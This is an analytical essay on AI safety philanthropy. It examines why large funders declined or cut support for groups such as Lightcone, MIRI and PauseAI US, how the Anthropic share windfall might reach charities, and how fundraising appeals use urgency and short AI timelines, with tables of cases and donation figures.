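Good Ventures' decision does not explain all the funding Lightcone lost. Open Philanthropy had already declined to keep funding some of Lightcone's work about a year before Good Ventures' announcement, and made an exit grant for that work in 2023. Habryka recalled that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff told him they were interested in funding only LessWrong. One project they declined was Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to help more donors give to the field. He suspected they had never seriously considered it. Another reader thought Open Philanthropy could reasonably leave that project to Jaan Tallinn, who already wanted to make large donations.

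Habryka was also a strong critic of the funder, writing in the same discussion that the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". His account may be accurate, but donors should not treat it as a neutral report of what the staff thought.

### Other reasons for saying no

A funder may decline a project because it thinks another would do more good. In animal welfare, for example, Moskovitz said that after long thought he was still not convinced he should fund work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. In AI safety, the clearest public example is Open Philanthropy's critical review of MIRI in 2016, though Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Groups have little reason to mention this kind of judgement when they ask the public for money, so it is probably more common than the appeals suggest.

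Disagreements about strategy are harder to document. PauseAI US's Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have close ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor, though KQED reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. But Coefficient Giving's staff could have turned PauseAI US down because they thought protests and a treaty were a poor way to reduce risk. The ties make a conflict of interest possible, but they are not evidence of why any particular application failed.

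Some funders hold back because they want a group to have other sources of money. The best example is Open Philanthropy's separation from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), since both sides explained it publicly.

A slow decision can have the same effect as a refusal on a group that is running out of money. In the 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that the organisation has too few people to investigate proposals. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and hiring rounds routinely add fewer staff than planned. A promising group can therefore go without a grant even when the funder has money to spare.

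The table lists the main cases in which a large funder cut back or declined to give. A dash means there is no clear public reason.

| What lost support | Funder | Reason given | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | — | — |
| Lightcone's other projects, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Interested only in LessWrong | Lightcone |
| LTFF's fixed grants, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | More independence on both sides | Both |
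| Digital minds research, 2024 | Good Ventures | Limited time and attention | Good Ventures |
| Lightcone, from 2024 | Good Ventures | Politics and reputation | Lightcone, with some support from Moskovitz |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | — | — |
| Apart Research, 2025 | LTFF | Request too large for a fund short of money | Apart |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Its usual funders | — | — |

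The funder explained itself in only three of the eight cases, if Moskovitz's comments about Lightcone count.

### Why appeals give a skewed picture

Accounts of why a funder rejected a group usually come from the group itself. Even an honest director may know only what the grantmaker wrote in a short email, and may prefer the explanation that reflects best on the group. Attributing a rejection to the funder's political constraints makes a better appeal than saying the funder found the group's last project disappointing.

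Funders seldom correct these accounts. Moskovitz wrote that he would not discuss specific decisions because any extra information gave critics more to attack. He had found that people in effective altruism tended to "give an inch, fight a mile", and chose to be "less legible instead". Several readers thanked him for being open in that discussion. Another was sad that Open Philanthropy's statements, though true, had begun to seem carefully crafted to look defensible.

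Groups with plenty of institutional money rarely make public appeals. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so it has little need to ask forum readers for small donations. Someone who knew the field only from its public drives would greatly underestimate how much technical research large funders support. Groups that closed quietly after a funder refused them are also missing from the appeals, and they might show what funders reject better than the groups that survived.

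Some groups that appeal to the public have had large funders for years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits about $21.6 million to five institutions: Open Philanthropy, SFF, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the LTFF and the Future of Life Institute. Forethought launched its 2025 appeal while Coefficient Giving and Longview were recommending the group to donors. Other groups never applied to the funder that readers assume turned them down. AI Safety Camp, for example, explained that it had not applied to Open Philanthropy's grant programmes.

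### When a large donor says yes

Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 is a strong reason not to read too much into an appeal. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and its staff come from the community that Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for. Even so, he made the gift within months of the December 2025 appeal, which a donor could have taken as a sign that he had ruled MIRI out.

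The gift came from Moskovitz personally, so it does not prove that Coefficient Giving would have made the same grant. It is also consistent with what he wrote in 2024, when he objected to answering for grants he did not feel strongly about, since he presumably felt strongly about this one. Or he may have changed his mind, since by 2026 he was backing Lightcone's grantmaking platform too.

SFF has matched gifts to groups that other funders declined. It offered Lightcone a match after Good Ventures had withdrawn, and AI Safety Camp a match after Open Philanthropy had refused to replace the camp's FTX money. But SFF gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round. Other funders also stepped in outside AI safety. In the EA Forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone describing the losses at Rethink Priorities wrote that The Navigation Fund, a grantmaker,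 had promised to sustain its insect welfare work through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other work on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding.

These differences matter because a single refusal means less when several funders decide independently. Suppose five funders each turn down 80% of applicants. About 33% of applicants will fail with all five if the funders decide independently, compared with 80% if four of them copy the first. Five independent refusals are therefore a much more serious test of a group than refusals from the largest funder and others that copy it.

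### What a grant database can settle

A database can show that a funder paid a group, how much and when. For example, Open Philanthropy's page on Lightcone gives the date of the exit grant, which was before Good Ventures' announcement. A database can also disprove a claim that a group has never had institutional support.

The end of a series of grants is much harder to interpret. The funder may have rejected a renewal, the group may not have applied, or it may still be spending a multi-year grant. The next grant may be awaiting investigation or missing from the database, as at least two very large Coefficient Giving grants were in 2026. Lightcone's page has the words "exit grant" but no reason for the exit. Databases generally leave out rejected applications, so nobody can use them to compare how often a funder rejects protest groups and research groups. They can also mislead because a personal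 gift, such as Moskovitz's to MIRI, need not appear in the records of the donor's foundation.

To learn more, donors would need funders to publish rejections with short reasons. The LTFF came closest with its fictionalised lists of near misses, which showed donors what kinds of work it was declining without embarrassing any applicant.

### More money from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, about twice its 2025 total, according to Smith. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that programme describes giving substantially more, deciding faster and launching Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new AI safety initiatives. These changes should help groups that missed out because the funder's staff were too busy. They will help less if Good Ventures, still Coefficient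 Giving's largest funder, is unwilling to support a group for political reasons.

Money from other donors could get around that limit. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. Other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. But Coefficient Giving told Transformer that over the previous few years it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing. Much of the outside money may therefore be unavailable for AI safety.

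### The Anthropic windfall

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The table uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), adjusted to the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. The staff and matching figures are based on a TechCrunch estimate.

| Source of money | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
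| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74B | No announced timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $21B | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on staff pledges | $49B | No date given |
| Co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118B | Up to a year after the listing, with some possibly released after six months |

The co-founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain. Anthropic describes them in a filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The staff programme is more concrete. About half the employees take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff.

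Habryka had given a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026, at a value of around $300 billion. He thought its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion by the end of 2027, but expected only about half of that to be distributed. Anthropic did go public, at five times the value he had predicted, but most employees still can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares. Groups running drives this December can therefore expect little of the new money before their deadlines, although Anthropic did let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

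The prospect of the windfall may already affect donors. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued in late 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities he cares about, his own dollars are worth more now than later. Another donor could see less reason to give now, expecting someone richer to pay soon. MIRI worried about a similar reaction when Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2016.

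Nobody knows how quickly the money will reach charities. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Alexander Berger projected $40 billion a year by assuming that donors would spend 10% of about $400 billion in charitable assets each year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, answered that wealthy people have tended to give 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, the same assets would produce only $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also warned that donors could take their tax deduction and leave the money for years in a donor-advised fund, an account for future gifts that has no minimum yearly payout. Berger was less worried because, as he understood it, these funds pay out around 20% a year on average.

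Berger expected new donors to defer to Coefficient Giving and other existing organisations "well under 50 percent" of the time. If he is right, groups that Coefficient Giving has declined to fund will have more people to ask. But those donors may not be very independent of one another. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post from March 2026, argues that Anthropic's staff share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, which will push their giving in similar directions. The post concedes that some staff may fund work like PauseAI's, just as employees of drug companies donate to critics of the industry.

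### Whether the money will reach Anthropic's critics

Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would receive little of the money from Anthropic share sales. It expected more to go to groups that test models, do alignment research or write practical rules for companies. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risk without slowing them down, which is very different from what PauseAI wants.

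Relations have since worsened. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The centre announced the statement under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is losing allies who helped create it. An employee who agrees with these critics could donate to them, but the donation would fund a campaign that might lower the value of the employee's remaining shares.

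There is some evidence that owning part of Anthropic does not stop people from funding its critics. Tallinn was also an early investor, and he is the main funder of SFF, which has supported MIRI and PauseAI US. In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he argued that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without these three investors, but conceded that their names might have helped it recruit. However, Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so their giving is weak evidence of what thousands of employees will do.

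By March 2026, Anthropic employees had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. Two of the four favour AI safety regulation and had backing from a group that Anthropic funds. The gifts show an interest in regulation, but they aren't evidence that employees will fund protests against their employer.

Critics of AI safety groups worry about the opposite problem. Crozier (2026) reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. A fall in Anthropic's share price could then reduce the budgets of the people who check its work, even if they never criticised it.

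Groups differ in whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, so a donor could not tell from their appeals whether a large gift from an Anthropic researcher would be welcome.

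## Urgency and short timelines in the appeals

Most appeals give donors a reason to hurry. The nonprofit may be running out of money, a match or tax deadline may be close, good projects may fall through without funding, or there may be little time left before AI becomes dangerous. Appeals often combine these reasons, but each needs different evidence, and a donor can believe one without believing the others.

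### Four kinds of urgency

The claim that a group will soon run out of money is the easiest to check. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, Oliver Habryka wrote that if the group raised less than $1.4 million, "I expect we will shut down". He published Lightcone's finances alongside the warning.

A match deadline puts pressure on donors even when the group has plenty of money. MIRI (2025) told readers that the first $1.6 million given "before December 31st will be matched 1:1", although it could already pay for 15 months of work. Any unclaimed matching money would go back to Jaan Tallinn, so the deadline was real. But someone who works part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had not asked for a match. Some of the urgency therefore came from how MIRI and SFF had arranged the grant. SFF's match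 for AI Safety Camp that winter had a later deadline, 31 March. An American who gives after the 31 December tax deadline can usually still deduct the gift, but a year later.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s second appeal in 2023, posted by Linch, quotes Habryka on "time-sensitive opportunities right now that will likely go unfunded". Many of these opportunities came from people who had just finished the MATS training programme and wanted to continue their research. Habryka advised donors to give in August rather than December because he expected more and larger funders to contribute by then. His argument depended on a temporary shortage of money and did not require short AI timelines. Forethought made a similar case in 2025 about job candidates it might not be able to hire.

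The claim that dangerous AI will arrive soon is the hardest one in the appeals to check. In the November 2026 roundup of grassroots groups, Gates wrote that "the window of opportunity to slow down AI is likely short" and that more money would be useful within "weeks, not months".

MIRI had used similar language eleven years earlier, but for a different reason. Soares wrote in its summer 2015 appeal that "time is of the essence", mostly because he wanted to influence a young field while it was still small. Concern about AI had spread quickly after a conference in Puerto Rico that January, and he worried that it might fade or that the field might direct it to nearer problems such as driverless cars. He also expected gifts in 2015 to go much further than gifts several years later. He wrote that most top researchers expected AI to rival humans across the board sometime this century.

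### The argument from short timelines

People with short timelines believe that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within a few years. The argument from that belief to an immediate donation needs at least five premises, and appeals seldom state them all.

| Premise | What an organisation can show |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI may arrive within a few years | Very little, since this is a forecast about the whole field |
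| Work has to happen before then to do much good | Very little, since this is also a forecast |
| Turning money into results takes time | How long its past hires and projects took |
| The group has good work it can't yet pay for | Its budget, its job candidates and its past results |
| Nobody else will pay for the work in time | Which funders have already refused, but not what they will do next |

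If all five are true, a gift to the group now will probably do more good than the same gift in a few years.

The two forecasts about AI apply equally to every AI safety group, so they may persuade someone to give this year but can't help that person choose between MIRI and Lightcone. To choose, donors need evidence that the groups can provide, such as what MIRI's past projects cost, which a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked about.

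A rough calculation shows how much the timeline matters. Suppose a donor can either give now or invest the money at 7% a year and give it in three years, and that each year there is a fixed chance *p* that donations become permanently useless. If a dollar given now is worth 1, waiting is worth (1.07 × (1 − *p*))³.

| Chance each year that the window closes | Value of waiting three years |
|---|---|
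| 5% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.42 |

Giving now and waiting are equally good when the yearly chance of dangerous AI arriving is about 6.5%. A donor can therefore prefer giving now without being sure that dangerous AI is close. But even at a 10% chance, waiting three years is better if the donor expects to find projects by then that do at least 12% more good per dollar, for example by learning much more about which groups are effective.

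The calculation also assumes that the group spends the money promptly. That was doubtful for MIRI in 2025 because its whole target was for reserves. Money it received that December would mostly stay in the bank until 2027 unless it led MIRI to hire faster. Reserves are sensible for a nonprofit, but building them up is in tension with MIRI's view that the next few years may be unusually important. A donor with very short timelines would get more for their money from a group that would spend it within months.

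Gates acknowledged that gifts take time to produce results. If the delay is a year and the window closes in six months, even a gift made today is too late. The argument for urgency works best when the window is short but still long enough for the group to act.

The premise that nobody else will pay is uncertain, but so is the new money that people expect soon. Much of that money depends on the value of AI companies, as Stan describes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce the money available from old and new funders at once.

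That possibility gives donors a reason to support groups before a crash. But a crash would probably also slow AI down, which would weaken the argument from short timelines. One of the comments Chen collected suggests that the lost funding might not matter much, because money would be worth far less in that world. Some campaigners disagree and want donors to fund protest groups in advance, so that the groups can act at the first signs of a crash, while AI companies are weak.

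### What happened after the warnings

| Appeal | Warning or target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, August 2023 | Good projects would probably go unfunded | It was "no longer very funding constrained" 15 days later |
| Lightcone, late 2024 | It needed $3M for the year | It raised $2.1M, and two funders later helped cover the rest |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | It would close without money within 30 days | It closed |
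| Lightcone, December 2025 | It would probably close below $1.4M | It raised slightly more than that and stayed open |
| MIRI, December 2025 | It wanted $6M for two years of reserves | It reached 57%, then received another $12.9M |

Donations and the match had changed the LTFF's position by the time of its update, so the update doesn't mean the appeal was wrong, even though it came very soon afterward. The fund could still afford only just over half of the grants it wanted to make, and that November it narrowly turned down projects it would have accepted the following June. Some applicants could wait seven months without losing much, perhaps, but a researcher who had just finished MATS and needed a salary might have taken another job.

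Lightcone's second warning applied only if the drive raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's counter passed that amount, so donors can't tell from the outcome what Habryka would have done with $1 million. In November 2026, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven and had decided the first round of grants on its new grantmaking platform.

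A group that warns it may close can survive because the warning brought in donations, or because it cut staff, delayed a payment or found a rescuer who heard about the appeal. Its survival is weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated, and how strong that evidence is depends on how well the drive did.

In a hypothetical set of 100 groups that warn they will close, half would close without the money, and the other half are exaggerating and would survive anyway. If 80% of the drives in each half succeed, 40 of the groups that needed the money survive, along with all 50 that didn't. A survivor then has a 44% chance of having needed the money, slightly below the original 50%. If only 20% succeed, the chance falls to 17%. Donors therefore have more reason to suspect a group that raises very little and carries on as before than one that meets its minimum.

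Lightcone's survival is weak evidence against its warnings, because both of its drives raised roughly what Habryka considered the minimum. The Center for AI Policy's closure is better evidence that its warning was sincere, although hiring mistakes also contributed to it.

MIRI never said it was about to close. The two large gifts of early 2026 made each December donation less important than it had seemed, but MIRI could not have told donors this in advance.

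### Do deadlines bring in more money?

MIRI's 2025 drive has unusually good figures on when donors gave. They gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. These figures exclude matching funds.

| Dates | Direct gifts | Share of the total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 December | $514,853 | 29% | $21,000 |
| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% | $118,000 |
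| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% | $582,000 |

Donors gave about 27 times as much on the last day as on an average day before Christmas. The late figures may be slightly too high because MIRI added payments afterwards.

The rush surprised some people following the drive. One reader extrapolated from the early pace and predicted that donors would give only about $368,000 by the end of the month. Another thought MIRI might lose $1.2 million of the match and called the situation "borderline catastrophic". Donors gave almost five times what the first reader had predicted. A nearly empty progress bar in mid-December is therefore a poor reason to think a drive will fail.

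By the final count, donors were still about $380,000 short of claiming the full match when 31 December began. MIRI believed that many donors gave late to help it reach the full match. But the match, the tax year and the drive all ended that night, so the timing of the gifts alone can't show which deadline mattered most.

MIRI's summer 2015 drive had neither a match nor a tax deadline, yet about 14% of the money arrived on the last day, roughly five times the daily average. The last day of the 2025 drive brought in 32%, ten times the average. A closing date by itself seems to attract late gifts, and the match and tax deadline may have added to the effect in 2025. Two drives ten years apart are too little evidence to be sure.

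A rush of donations before a deadline doesn't prove that the deadline raised more money overall, because some donors would have given anyway and waited until the end. Others may give early in response to an urgent appeal and then skip their usual gift. In September 2023, Linch thought some of the LTFF's regular donors had probably moved their gifts forward because of its unusually urgent needs. Those gifts helped with the immediate shortage but may have left the fund with less later.

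Experiments give mixed support for using deadlines. In an experiment published in 2022 by Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, people could earn a donation for charity by completing an online survey. Some had a week to respond, some had a month, and others had no deadline. People with no deadline were the most likely to respond, and people with a month, which is about as long as many December drives, were the least likely. The researchers suggest that people took the month as permission to put the task off, and some then forgot. The participants gave their time rather than their own money, so the result may not apply to MIRI's donors, but it is a reason to doubt that adding a deadline always helps.

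### Objections to urgent appeals

Appeal writers often depend on the donations for their salaries, so even sincere ones have a reason to believe that their work is urgent and that their group is the right one to do it. Donors can partly correct for this by relying on claims that are easy to check, such as the budget, and by looking for statements that might reduce donations. In the LTFF's appeal, for example, Habryka told donors that he had a number of reservations about the fund and was unsure how valuable anything beyond about $2 million would be. The LTFF's September update also gave donors less reason to keep giving by announcing that the worst was over.

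Repeated urgent appeals may also tire donors. In 2018 Damgaard and Gravert reported an experiment in which reminders from a charity increased donations but also led many more people to leave its mailing list. Counting only the money raised would miss that loss. AI safety groups face a similar risk with a much smaller pool of donors, many of whom receive appeals from several groups each December. There are no figures on how many have stopped giving for this reason. MIRI avoided the problem by holding no drives for six years, then attracted 195 new donors in 2025. It could afford to wait because of its cryptocurrency gifts.

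A group can lose credibility if it predicts disaster by a certain date and the date passes. AI safety groups usually avoid naming a date. Habryka, who thinks the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short, wrote in his own appeal only that AI would be a big deal "probably reasonably soon". Vague wording is safer for the group, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to give now or in three years.

Donors who remember MIRI's 2015 appeal might wonder why giving is still urgent. One answer is that Soares never set a date, and he was at least partly right that later gifts would matter less, since far more money now goes to AI safety. Another is that a warning can be reasonable even if the danger arrives later than feared, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that doesn't burn down. Both answers are fair, but a group could use them to defend almost any warning, no matter how often its earlier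 warnings were wrong.

Warnings about money can be much more precise than warnings about AI timelines. Before a drive, a group can publish what it will cut at each level of funding, as Lightcone partly did, and afterwards it can report what it actually cut. Donors could then judge its next warning by its record, even if they disagreed about when dangerous AI would arrive.
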